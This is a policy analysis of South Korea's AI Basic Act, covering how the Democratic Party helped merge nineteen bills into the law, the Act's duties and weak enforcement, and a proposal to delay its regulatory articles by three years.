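# The Democratic Party of Korea and South Korea's AI Basic Act: Passing the Law and Delaying Its Rules

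## The party, the law and the provisions that could be delayed

The Democratic Party of Korea (더불어민주당, or the Democratic Party) is the larger of South Korea's two main parties and is to the left of its rival, the conservative People Power Party. The AI Basic Act (the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust) is the country's general law on AI. Most of it concerns state support for the industry, but a short series of articles imposes duties on companies that supply AI. The National Assembly, South Korea's single-chamber parliament, passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

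Between those two dates, the Democratic Party went from opposition to government. In December 2024 it held a majority in the Assembly, while President Yoon Suk Yeol of the People Power Party headed the executive. Yoon declared martial law on 3 December and then withdrew it, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Twelve days later, the Assembly passed the AI bill with little dispute. The digital-rights network APC says the bill passed under the banner of "cooperation for people's livelihood" and that only civil society groups objected. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* also describes overwhelming support from both parties. The Democratic candidate, Lee Jae Myung, won the presidential election on 3 June 2025.

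The presidency gave the party control of the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry), which enforces the AI Basic Act. In opposition, the party could try to amend the law but could not influence how strictly officials applied it. Since June 2025 it has been able to do both. The party also held eleven of the twenty seats on the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the science committee), which handles AI bills, on 1 March 2026, according to Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. That majority lets it pass an AI bill in committee without votes from other parties. A Democrat, Song Gi-heon, chaired the committee that September, as 서 (2026), in *과방위, 플랫폼·티빙·AI 현안 점검…이진숙 '회피 결의안' 공방도[종합]*, reported.

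### How a bill becomes law

Lawmakers and the government may both introduce bills. Park is a law professor at Seoul National University who serves on the presidential AI council and has argued for years that this law needs rewriting. He writes that ministries often have lawmakers introduce bills because this avoids the advance public notice and regulatory impact assessment that a government bill needs. An AI bill goes to the science committee, where a subcommittee works through the text before the full committee votes. If several bills cover the same subject, the committee can replace them with a single bill, known as a committee alternative, as it did with nineteen bills in this case. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee then checks the wording and the fit with other statutes, and the plenary votes. Once the bill reaches the government, the president has 15 days to veto it by sending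 it back. Otherwise it becomes law on promulgation.

The subcommittee took up the AI Basic Act on 21 November 2024, and the bill reached the plenary five weeks later. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the science committee's approval to 26 November and the Legislation and Judiciary Committee's to 17 December. The act was promulgated on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, and firms then had a year to prepare.

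The chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee knew that the text had gaps. He told colleagues to pass it first and amend it later, and in Park's translation he spoke of setting off "with the passenger doors open". But an amendment has to go through the same legislative process as the original bill, and it can stall at any stage. An earlier merged AI bill cleared the subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024.

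A presidential enforcement decree and the science ministry's notices and guidelines determine much of what the AI Basic Act means in practice, including how large an AI system must be before the safety duties apply. These rules rank below the statute and need no vote in the Assembly.

### What the Act promotes and what it regulates

The official table of contents, translated into English by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), shows how the Act is divided. Articles 6 to 12 cover a national AI plan and the bodies that steer policy, including an AI Safety Institute. Articles 13 to 26 cover training data, data centres, start-ups, skilled staff and expansion abroad. Articles 31 to 36 set out companies' duties, and Articles 40 and 43 provide the means of enforcing them. Lee (2026) notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, that lawmakers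 often describe 80 to 90 percent of the Act as promotional.

That share has kept growing. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that an amendment promulgated two days before the Act took effect dealt with AI research institutes and defined training data. In October 2026, 이 (2026) reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* that another amendment requires projects that build training data with public money to share it through a central hub.

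### Who owes what under Articles 31 to 36

The duties fall on "AI business operators", which are firms that develop and supply AI and firms that offer products or services using AI that someone else developed. They owe most of these duties to "users", meaning whoever receives the product or service.

The science ministry interprets "operator" and "user" in a way that exempts many companies from the law's duties. Park gives the example of a recruitment tool that one firm builds, a start-up resells and another company uses to choose staff. The builder and the reseller are operators. The hiring company counts as a user, so the law protects it and imposes no duties on it, while the job applicant is neither operator nor user. Park doubts that courts would accept this interpretation, since the ministry's guidelines do not bind judges.

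Several articles apply only to high-impact AI. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation by Georgetown University's CSET, defines this as a system that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and that operates in a listed area. These areas include energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport, medical devices, biometric data in criminal investigations, hiring, lending, decisions by public bodies and the assessment of pupils. The government can add more by decree. In practice the category is much smaller than the list suggests, because the ministry's guideline excludes most uses in which a human makes the final decision. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that few systems qualified apart from self-driving cars that need no driver under set conditions.

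Article 31, on transparency, imposes three duties. A firm whose product or service uses high-impact or generative AI must tell users so in advance. A firm that offers generative AI must mark the output as AI-made. If an AI system produces sound, images or video that people could mistake for the real thing, the firm must disclose this in a way that users will clearly notice, with some latitude for works of art. The second and third duties overlap, which Park attributes to a drafting error. Under the decree, a line in the terms of service or on the packaging is enough for the advance notice. Private individuals who make deepfakes with these tools have no duties under the article, because they are not business operators. In July 2026 the Democratic lawmaker Kim Woo-young and sixteen colleagues proposed to narrow the marking duty further by exempting simple editing such as colour correction (안,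 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

The safety duties in Article 32 apply only to very large AI systems. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, run a risk management system to monitor for and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. The decree sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations over the whole of training. To be covered, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. Park writes that in early 2026 no Korean model reached the threshold and only a few American ones probably did. The ministry's notice on how to carry out the duties was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA, a software industry lobby, asked for a further delay (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안*, 2026).

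Under Article 33 every operator must check in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and may ask the minister for a ruling if in doubt. If the answer is yes, Article 34 applies, and it is the heaviest of the set. The operator must have:

- a plan for managing risks;
- a plan for explaining, as far as technically feasible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used;
- a plan for protecting users;
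- human oversight of the system;
- documents that prove all of this;
- any further measure that the presidential AI council decides on.

Article 35 imposes a weaker duty. An operator that builds high-impact AI into a product or service "shall endeavor" to assess beforehand how it will affect people's basic rights, and public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed this way. This is the only provision in the Act that protects people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as the job applicant.

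The argument over delay centres on Articles 31 to 35, the Act's regulatory articles. Article 36 applies only to foreign operators with no address in South Korea. They must appoint a domestic agent if they pass any of several thresholds, including total annual sales of 1 trillion won, AI sales of 10 billion won, and an average of a million users in the country over the last three months of the previous year. The agent files the safety results and deals with the ministry on high-impact AI.

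### What a breach costs

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000, and a firm can be fined for only three violations. The law firm Shin & Kim lists them from Article 43 in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024): failing to give the advance notice required by Article 31(1), failing to appoint a domestic agent under Article 36(1), and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation under Article 40(3). Such an order can come only after a fact-finding investigation, which the minister may open after discovering or suspecting a breach, or after receiving a report or complaint. Article 40 also limits which duties can be investigated.

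| Duty | Can the ministry investigate under Article 40? | What can lead to a fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice that a service uses AI, Art. 31(1) | No | The breach itself |
| Marking AI output and realistic fakes, Art. 31(2)–(3) | Yes | Disobeying an order |
| Safety of very large systems, Art. 32(1)–(2) | Yes | Disobeying an order |
| Checking whether AI is high-impact, Art. 33(1) | No | Nothing |
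| Measures for high-impact AI, Art. 34(1) | Yes | Disobeying an order |
| Impact assessment, Art. 35(1) | No | Nothing |
| Domestic agent, Art. 36(1) | No | The breach itself |

If a company releases an image generator that doesn't mark its pictures, the ministry can investigate a complaint, find a breach and order the company to add the mark. The company risks the 30 million won fine only if it ignores the order. The same is true of a developer that never assessed the risks of a very large model. The most serious duties in the Act therefore carry a weaker penalty than the duty to put a notice in the terms of service.

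Press accounts often skip these steps. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that failing to label generative AI could bring the fine, and Lee writes much the same about images from xAI's model Grok. Lee also lists four triggers for the fine, including a leak of sensitive information by members of the national AI committee. That leak is an offence under Article 42, a separate criminal provision unrelated to how companies supply AI. Venture Square's guide for start-ups, *The Basic AI Act*, correctly puts the investigation first, then the order, then a fine for failing to comply.

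The fine will not worry a large company. Lee contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, where the top fine is 35 million euros. Smaller firms were more concerned about the investigation, which can begin with a single complaint. In April 2025 The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* called it one of the law's most controversial provisions and reported fears that one investigation could cripple a start-up. The subcommittee added the clause late, on 21 November 2024, and dealt with it the same day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*.

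### Three ways to delay

The Assembly can postpone the duty by amending Article 34 to take effect later. Until then, a firm without a risk management plan would break no law, and the ministry would have no violation to investigate. In August 2025, Colorado's legislature delayed the start of the state's AI law from 1 February to 30 June 2026. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules on high-risk AI by up to 16 months. In South Korea, the Democratic lawmaker Hwang Jung-a proposed delaying the regulatory articles by three years.

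The Assembly can also postpone only the penalty, by giving Article 43 a later date. Firms would then have to mark their output from the first day, but nobody could fine them for failing to do so until Article 43 took effect. If the amendment left Article 40 in force, officials could still investigate and issue orders in the meantime, but they could not enforce those orders with fines. Postponing the duty and postponing the penalty are both forms of statutory deferral. Each must pass through the committees and the plenary, and ends on a date that a minister cannot change.

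The remaining option is for the ministry to leave duties and penalties in force but not use its powers, which needs no vote. Article 40 suits this approach because it permits but does not require the minister to investigate. The science ministry chose this option in January 2026. Shin & Kim describe a grace period of at least a year that covers investigations, corrective orders and fines. A firm that leaves its images unmarked during that period is still in breach and is relying on the restraint of officials, who can lengthen or shorten the period on their own authority.

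The choice between postponing a duty and not enforcing it matters more for some articles than for others. A firm that neglects Article 33 or 35 faces no consequences, so only postponing those duties would change anything. A firm that fails to mark AI output ordinarily gets a chance to correct this before it faces a fine, so non-enforcement would mainly spare it the investigation.

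## How nineteen bills became one law

The previous National Assembly had AI bills before it for almost four years and passed none of them. The first dated from July 2020, according to the science ministry's account in *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*, from the Korean daily Asia Economy (The Asia Business Daily in English). The main bill dated from December 2022 and lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024. Only one of its seven original sponsors, the Democrat Min Hyung-bae, won a seat in the next Assembly, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*.

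Much of the trouble came from one principle, "allow first, regulate later" (우선허용·사후규제), under which companies could develop and release AI products freely and the state would add rules afterwards if it saw a need. Civic groups fought this clause and later said they had got it removed before the bill lapsed, although Asia Economy still listed it in the bill in May 2024. Andrews, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, cites Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer at VeraSafe, who attributes the bill's failure to this approach and to growing worry about generative AI and deepfakes. Companies weren't happy with the outcome either. One industry insider told Asia Economy that a company might not survive if late rules forced it to close a running service.

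### Who sponsored the bills

The new Assembly opened on 30 May 2024, and its members began introducing AI bills again almost at once. There were six by early August, ten by late September and eleven by the end of October. The subcommittee merged nineteen bills on 21 November. Shin & Kim's list of the sponsors breaks down as follows.

| Party | Bills | Lead sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Party | 11 | Jo In-cheol, Min Hyung-bae, Kwon Chil-seung, Han Min-soo, Hwang Hee, Lee Hoon-ki, Kim Woo-young, Lee Jeong-heon, Hwang Jung-a, Chung Dong-young, Choi Min-hee |
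| People Power Party | 5 | Jeong Jeom-sig, Ahn Cheol-soo, Kim Sung-won, Bae Jun-young, Jeong Hee-yong |
| Rebuilding Korea Party | 1 | Lee Hae-min |
| Joint bills | 2 | Jo Seoung-lae (Democratic Party), Lee In-seon (People Power Party) |

The Rebuilding Korea Party is a smaller opposition party. Democrats led twelve of the nineteen bills, counting Jo Seoung-lae's joint bill. One of the twelve came from Hwang Jung-a, who later proposed postponing the law's regulatory articles.

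### How far the Democratic bills differed from the rest

The bills don't divide as neatly by party as press coverage suggested. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* describes the People Power Party as putting industry first and the Democrats as caring more about safety rules.

The best evidence comes from a joint opinion that four civil society groups sent to the Assembly on 31 October 2024, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (Civil Society Opinion on the AI Bills). The groups were the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They wanted a much stricter law and judged every bill accordingly, but they also set out, clause by clause, what each of the eleven bills then pending contained. Seven of those bills were Democratic and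 four came from the People Power Party. Counting the clauses by party gives this picture:

| Provision | Democratic bills (of 7) | People Power Party bills (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list of duties for high-risk AI | 5 | 3 |
| Penalty for breaching those duties | 0 | 0 |
| Notice and marking of generative AI | 3 | 3 |
| Safety duty for generative AI | 0 | 1 |
| AI safety institute | 0 | 2 |
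| Non-discrimination and transparency as principles | 2 | 1 |
| Ban on some kinds of AI | 1 | 0 |
| Rights for users of high-risk AI | 1 | 0 |
| Reporting duties for general-purpose models | 1 | 0 |
| Impact assessment | 1 | 0 |
| "Allow first, regulate later" | 1 | 1 |

The most ambitious safeguards were all in Democratic bills, but each appeared in only one bill, and no bill contained them all. The People Power Party did at least as well on ordinary safeguards. Its main bill, by Jeong Jeom-sig, was the only one of the eleven with a safety duty for generative AI. Only Jeong's bill and one by Ahn Cheol-soo, of the same party, provided for a safety institute, which the final Act includes.

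Kwon Chil-seung's bill was the only one to ban any AI, and it came with penalties. It included broad exceptions to the ban, but left a presidential decree to define which kinds of AI were banned and which systems were high-risk. President Yoon's government would have written that decree, so the ban could have been strict, trivial or empty. The four groups welcomed the article containing the ban but criticised this part of it.

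Kwon, who had run the Ministry of SMEs and Startups in 2021 and 2022, said in Asia Economy's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'* that the law was mainly meant to promote the industry and keep private investment stable, with regulation alongside. He compared AI to a kitchen knife, saying that the law forbids people to stab or threaten anyone with one, but nobody concludes that the state should control how knives are made. He thought that having no rules at all was a bigger risk for business than a short delay while lawmakers settled their differences, and that the opposition was unlikely to reject such a law outright.

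Hwang Hee went further in what he called an AI responsibility bill, which separated the duties of developers from those of firms that use AI to provide a service. Developers of high-risk AI would have had to assess its dangers, keep records that allow others to trace its results, protect it against cyberattacks and explain how the algorithm works. Service firms would have had to monitor the system, tell users about it and explain serious risks. Users could have demanded an explanation, objected to or refused the service, and asked for the relevant records. If the company withheld the records, users could have sought an order for their release. Hwang's list of high-risk uses also included prosecution and immigration, which most other bills left out. The bill's weak point was the word "user", because the groups couldn't tell whether it covered a welfare applicant assessed by a machine.

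Kim Woo-young's bill is the hardest to classify. It was the only one to define general-purpose models, and it would have required companies with high-risk ones to report on their training data, safety tests and cybersecurity. It also distinguished most clearly between those who supply an AI system and those who run it. But it had no marking requirement for generative AI, and it brought back "allow first, regulate later", as did Kim Sung-won's bill from the opposing party.

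The remaining four Democratic bills in the comparison, those of Jo In-cheol, Min Hyung-bae, Han Min-soo and Lee Hoon-ki, largely follow Jeong Jeom-sig's. They list similar high-risk areas and place similar requirements on companies, close to those in Article 34 of the final Act. Jo's bill added an emergency stop for AI products and exemptions from regulation for companies running trials. Lee's added an impact assessment, but companies only had to make an effort to carry one out, and Article 35 of the Act has the same weakness.

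Chang Yeo-kyung, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, suspects that lobbying led to so many similar bills. In Kim Seong-yi's interview *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), she says that members of the reviewing subcommittee introduced most of the bills, which differed only slightly. She had seen the same thing with an insurance bill in the previous Assembly, and believes the industry was keeping backup bills ready in that case. Chang remembers nineteen AI bills already pending in August 2024, which doesn't match the counts made at the time, but the October comparison supports her claim that the bills were similar.

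It is unclear whether lobbying explains this, because Chang gives no direct evidence of who drafted the bills. Lawmakers in both parties could also have started from the bill that had just lapsed, and three of the new ones, two from the People Power Party and one Democratic, had nearly the same title. Ministries also give drafts to friendly lawmakers, and Chang says that the science ministry drove the process. These explanations are compatible, and in any case the number of Democratic bills is a poor measure of how much the party shaped the law.

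The comparison leaves out the other eight of the nineteen bills, including four Democratic ones. One of those four may have been stricter, but its provisions would still have had to be kept in the merger to become law.

### From the hearing to a deal

The science committee held its first hearing on the subject on 24 September. Its Democratic chair, Choi Min-hee, urged her colleagues to combine their bills into one. Her own bill was one of the nineteen, though not one of the eleven in the October comparison. Most of the experts wanted a short law. Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG's AI research institute and later science minister in the Democratic government, recommended a minimal set of standards that lawmakers could refine over time. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted the law to state only principles common to all sectors and leave the rest to separate rules. Yoo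 Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy pressed for effective enforcement.

The four groups took up Yoo's point in their October opinion. None of the eleven bills penalised a company for neglecting its high-risk duties. Three Democrats proposed letting the minister recommend that companies comply, but the groups doubted that this would achieve much. They accepted that the duties were too vague to carry penalties and concluded that lawmakers should first make them more precise. They saw no reason to hurry a law that would do little about high-risk AI. According to the groups, the ministry replied that penalties needed a social consensus, and they asked whether the other provisions didn't need one too.

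The parties did hurry. Their policy chiefs agreed on the AI Basic Act on 13 November, and eight days later the subcommittee merged the nineteen bills and approved the result, as Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'* reported. APC counts only two subcommittee meetings on the whole law. At the meeting that approved the merged bill, members voted to repeal an unpopular law on mobile phone subsidies. The parties quarrelled over what should replace the subsidy law, and a People Power Party lawmaker complained that the new rules were stricter than the old ones.

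### What the subcommittee dropped and what it added

The ban on certain kinds of AI was dropped because companies feared too much regulation. The civil society groups had argued for a ban modelled on the EU's, which forbids social scoring, some predictive policing and building face databases from scraped pictures, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover. They expected a ban to become harder to introduce over time, since companies that had already built such systems would resist it. They also thought it unfair to let companies invest in something the state might later outlaw.

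Lee Hae-min, the former Google employee who had sponsored the Rebuilding Korea Party's bill, defended the omission a week after the subcommittee vote. "You cannot regulate imagination," he said in Asia Economy's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. He argued that a basic law should be a flexible frame and that lawmakers could write specific rules for each field later. He thought regulation should above all help an industry grow, as traffic lights helped the car industry.

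The first half of this reply isn't convincing, because the groups had named practices that already existed, including the American company Clearview AI's face database. According to APC, the South Korean police had also developed and tested cameras meant to identify and track people and predict crime. Lee's second point is better, since a law on policing could restrict such cameras more precisely than a general AI law. But it would need its own majority, and until it passed, nothing in the AI Basic Act would prohibit them. In any case, if Kwon's article was the model, the subcommittee dropped only a power to ban things by decree, not an actual prohibition.

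"High-impact AI" was Lee's own term. Most of the earlier bills referred to AI in "high-risk areas", while Kwon and Hwang Hee used "high-risk AI". Lee conceded that his term covered roughly the same fields, but he wanted to change which people the law focused on. He thought rules about risk tend to deal with the company that builds a service and the customer who uses it, and can miss other people the service affects. He gave the example of a celebrity whose voice someone uses to train a voice model.

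Lee got the idea into the Act, which defines "affected persons", but the definition has little effect. Oh Byoung-il, Jinbonet's president, points out in APC's article that the Act gives these people no rights or remedies. Chang is more pleased with the definition and counts it as a gain for civil society, along with the impact assessment and the removal of "allow first, regulate later". She argues that the concept is central to protecting people's rights where AI is used, but admits that it protects nobody yet. A hospital that uses AI, like the hiring company in Park's example, is only a "user" and owes its patients no explanation.

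Companies objected to the term "high-impact" for a different reason. 박, a reporter at the news site MyDaily, found in early December that they couldn't tell whether it would cover their services, and that they wanted the law to specify types and sizes of model. Makers of self-driving cars and medical devices might face a second layer of rules on top of those for their own industry, and a third if the broadcasting regulator's planned law on protecting AI users passed. Smaller firms worried about the cost of marking AI output.

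The subcommittee also added the power to investigate companies, and the final text includes fines. On these points the merged bill was stricter than any of the eleven in the comparison, though the fines were small. The groups had asked for more precise duties along with penalties, but the duties for high-impact AI stayed about as general as in Jeong's bill.

### The votes

The full science committee approved the merged bill unanimously on 26 November, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On 3 December, Park expected the Legislation and Judiciary Committee to consider the bill on the 9th and the plenary to consider it on the 10th. Yoon declared martial law that night. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 17 December, three days after the Assembly impeached Yoon.

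The Democrat Kim Yong-min asked the most pointed question there, about Article 4, which exempts AI for defence and national security and leaves the details to a decree. Kim feared this would amount to "broadly excluding everything". He cited reports that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the martial law crisis, and asked whether the exemption could cover such use. He suggested treating military AI as high-impact instead. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that this was a basic law and that defence could have its own law later, as Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported. The exemption stayed. Oh calls it a "toxic clause" and says it was added late.

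Another Democrat, Kim Hyun, opposed a culture ministry official's proposal to protect copyright holders by making companies disclose a list of the data on which they train generative AI. She called it unacceptable and unnecessary, since special provisions in other laws already take precedence over the Act. Yoo agreed, adding that Han Duck-soo, who was standing in for Yoon, had settled the matter that morning and that the official had bypassed her superiors. Kim Hyun thus helped to keep the requirement out of the Act. The four groups had asked for something similar in October, and a bill from Kim Woo-young, also a Democrat, would have made some companies report on their training data to the government.

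Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to the investigation power because it hadn't been in the original bills and he thought adding such provisions during a merger was bad practice. His objection is the only one of the three that fits the press story of a pro-industry right and a pro-safety left. The committee approved the bill the same morning.

The plenary passed it on 26 December. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted in favour, one voted against and three abstained. Asia Economy's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* gives these totals without a roll call, so it isn't clear whether Kim Yong-min was among the four who didn't vote in favour. Every Democrat present voted for it, except any who were among those four.

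Oh writes that no lawmaker fought to protect people's safety and rights. That is a little harsh on Hwang Hee, who had drafted such rights, and on Kim Yong-min. But it is a fair description of the result, because the law included neither the rights nor the limit on military AI, and their party voted for it anyway. The bill reached the government on 10 January 2025. By then Choi Sang-mok had replaced Han as acting president, and he let it become law.

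## The proposal to postpone the regulatory articles for three years

The first organised complaint about the AI Basic Act came on 31 December 2024, five days after the plenary vote, when the Korea Internet Corporations Association published an issue paper from its research institute titled "Promotion Laws That Block Industry". The association's members include Naver, Kakao, Coupang, Google Korea, Netflix and Meta.

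According to Asia Economy's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the institute mainly objected that the Act gave no specific standard for a "significant impact" on life, safety or basic rights, so a company in the early stages of developing a system couldn't tell whether the rules for high-impact AI would cover it. The institute also expected the duties to cost companies money and slow their launches, and pointed out that the United States and Japan left more to the industry. It thought the ministry could start an investigation too easily, since a simple complaint was enough. It asked for a prompt review and amendment of the Act, but not yet for a later starting date.

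### From amendment to postponement

The association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, asked at a science committee hearing on 25 February 2025 for the promotional provisions to start on time and the regulatory ones to be delayed by about two to three years, then phased in. According to Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, he argued that South Korea would be the first country to put such a law fully into practice, which could heavily burden the whole industry. He also worried that a competitor could trigger the investigation power with a false report.

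The law professor Choi Kyung-jin, who had asked for a short law the previous September, told the same hearing that the problem lay in uncertain concepts such as "high-impact". But he was working on a different remedy, and that day the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Society, which he heads, set up a committee of 65 experts to study amendments to the Act's scope, duties and sanctions. A senior science ministry official conceded much of the criticism in Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. The official explained that the ministry had considered the law urgent and decided to enact it first and supplement it later by amendment or decree.

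### What Hwang's bill would have changed

On 17 April 2025 Hwang Jung-a and fellow Democrats introduced Bill No. 2209896. Hwang, a space scientist who entered the Assembly in 2024, had been the lead sponsor of one of the nineteen bills behind the Act. Her new bill would have postponed Articles 31 to 35 from January 2026 to January 2029 and let the rest of the Act begin on schedule. According to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025), she warned in a statement that premature regulation could make the country miss a "golden opportunity" to become an AI power as global competition intensified.

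South Korea was in an election campaign at the time, as the Constitutional Court had removed President Yoon on 4 April and voters were to choose his successor on 3 June. In *What brought South Korea AI law to brink of revision before implementation*, Choonsik Yoo of MLex (2025) links the bill to strong pushback from businesses while the parties were competing hard for votes. He also notes that opinion had quickly turned against a law that had been a source of national pride a few months earlier. By April, the country's competitiveness had become the argument for delaying the law's rules, although the worry at the science committee's first hearing, in September 2024, had been that delays in passing an AI law would harm competitiveness (The Korea Times, 2024).

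Yoo writes that the bill would have cut the share of regulation in the Act to zero, which is nearly right. Six of the Act's seven main duties for companies are in Articles 31 to 35, and none of those six would have applied until 2029. The ministry would have kept its power to investigate under Article 40, but that power could not have led to orders or fines because there would have been no breaches of those articles to investigate.

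The bill made an exception for Article 36, which would still have required large foreign operators to appoint a domestic agent from January 2026 or risk a fine. But the agent's work arises from Articles 32 to 34, which the bill would have postponed. For three years, these agents would have had almost nothing to do, and the only fine left for companies under the Act would have applied only to foreign ones. Seoul would probably have struggled to defend this to the Trump administration, and a bill meant to remove burdens should probably have postponed Article 36 too.

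Some softer provisions would also have taken effect on time. Article 30 encourages companies to have high-impact AI tested and certified before they supply it, but a company that doesn't faces no penalty. The criminal offence in Article 42 would have applied as well, but it doesn't regulate what companies sell.

### Would three years have helped?

The best argument for delay was that the Act was vague. The lawmakers and officials behind it knew it was unfinished, and it seems unfair to make companies comply with a standard that nobody has yet defined. Park Seong-ho thought decrees and official interpretations would come too slowly for such a fast-moving industry. A company unsure about its product could ask the minister for a ruling, but it might have to hold back the launch while it waited.

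Postponement would not clarify any definitions, though, because it would not oblige anyone to rewrite the text or fill in the details. Park Seong-ho seems to have recognised this. On 23 April, six days after Hwang introduced her bill, he told a press conference that he had advocated a three-year postponement but was not sure that it was the best solution on its own. He wanted to see the draft enforcement decree before judging, and planned to ask for exceptions and a narrower scope.

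His example, in Asia Economy's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations*, was the duty to mark AI output. He imagined a short AI voice clip that had to carry a ten-second disclaimer, and a beautiful video spoiled by a large notice. These complaints about how companies should mark their output are reasonable, but the government could deal with them in the decree within months, without letting realistic fakes go unmarked until 2029.

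The argument from cost has a similar weakness. Compliance is harder for a ten-person start-up than for Naver, which can hire lawyers, but Hwang's bill would have given both the same relief, along with Google and Meta. It would also have postponed the safety duties for very large AI systems, which probably would not have applied to any Korean start-up. Lawmakers worried about start-ups could have exempted small companies or given them more time. Hwang herself had moved in this direction by October 2025, when she asked the ministry to give ventures and start-ups about three years' relief from investigations and fines, according to Asia Economy's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*.

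The most detailed criticism of the regulatory articles came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that Hwang later cited. Its researchers Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar argued in *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025) that the Act's promotional part was systematic and forward-looking, but that its regulatory part misdiagnosed the risks of AI. They thought the computing threshold, labelling requirements and designation of high-impact AI would add to companies' paperwork without making them more accountable, and recommended that the Assembly restructure the law. If they are right, postponing the duties from 2026 to 2029 would not improve them, which is a reason to change them instead.

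Park Seong-ho's point about being first was partly true. The EU's bans on certain uses of AI had applied since 2 February 2025, but its main duties for high-risk systems were not due until August 2026, about six months after South Korea's. The EU's law also had critics in Europe, including President Emmanuel Macron of France, who had told CNN in February that Europe was falling behind because of it. This was a reason to let Europe go first and learn from its mistakes, but on the EU's schedule at the time, that meant waiting less than a year. Even the European Commission's later proposal would have delayed many of those duties only to December 2027, more than a year before Hwang's date.

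Regulation may also have had little to do with South Korea's position in the race. At the February hearing, the science ministry cited a March 2024 survey that put South Korea 1.3 years behind the United States in AI technology, Europe 1.0 years behind and China 0.9. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, used these figures to show that the country was trailing even Europe. They support Hwang's sense of urgency, but the survey predates both the EU's law and South Korea's, so it can't show that such laws slow anyone down.

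Yang Seung-yeop's *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025) describes the Act as a mixture of a European approach based on rights and an American one based on promoting industry, with somewhat more weight on the second. Hwang's bill would have shifted the Act much further toward promoting industry. Companies would have received state help with data, computing and staff from the start, while the duties the same law placed on them would have taken effect three years later.

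In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, an interview from June 2026, Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights argues that AI is already causing harm and testing citizens' rights and democratic principles, though the damage may still look fragmented. The interview draws attention to systems used in hiring, welfare, finance and public administration, which people rarely see. Delay seems much harder to justify if people are already losing jobs or benefits because of such systems than if the dangers are still to come.

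Still, the regulatory articles would have done little for many of these people. Job applicants, for example, have no rights under the Act, though they might benefit indirectly from Article 34, because a supplier that has to manage risks and provide for human oversight may sell the employer a better tool. The clearest loss from postponement would have been the marking of realistic fakes, which helps anyone who sees or hears the fakes.

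People would still have had some protection during the postponement. Yang points out that Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act already gives people some rights over AI that processes their data. But that article covers decisions by fully automated systems, so it does little for an applicant when a manager looks over the machine's ranking and signs it. It also doesn't require anyone to label a fake video.

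A long postponement would also have given companies less reason to prepare. In April 2025 they had nine months left, and a company that expected to need a risk management plan in January had to start writing one. Under Hwang's bill it could have put this off for years. The new date also fell after the Assembly election due in April 2028, so a newly elected Assembly would have had to decide whether to keep it. By then companies would have spent three more years designing products without the duties in mind, which would have given them a stronger reason to ask for another extension. The civil society groups had made much the same point about a ban in October 2024.

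The arguments for delay supported a short postponement until the decree was ready, or a longer one for small companies, but not three years for everyone.

### One group's bill

Any ten members of the Assembly can introduce a bill, and this one remained an initiative of Hwang and her co-sponsors. She introduced it ten days before the Democratic Party nominated Lee Jae Myung for president. During his campaign, Lee promised full support for AI development, but there is no sign that he or the party adopted the three-year postponement as policy.

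His victory didn't speed up the bill. Shortly after the inauguration, Hwang herself told MLex that the Assembly was unlikely to review it soon because the new government had not yet settled the details of its AI policy. She did not say that the party had rejected the idea. Yoo (2025) reported her comments on 9 June in *AI law revision may not proceed quickly*.

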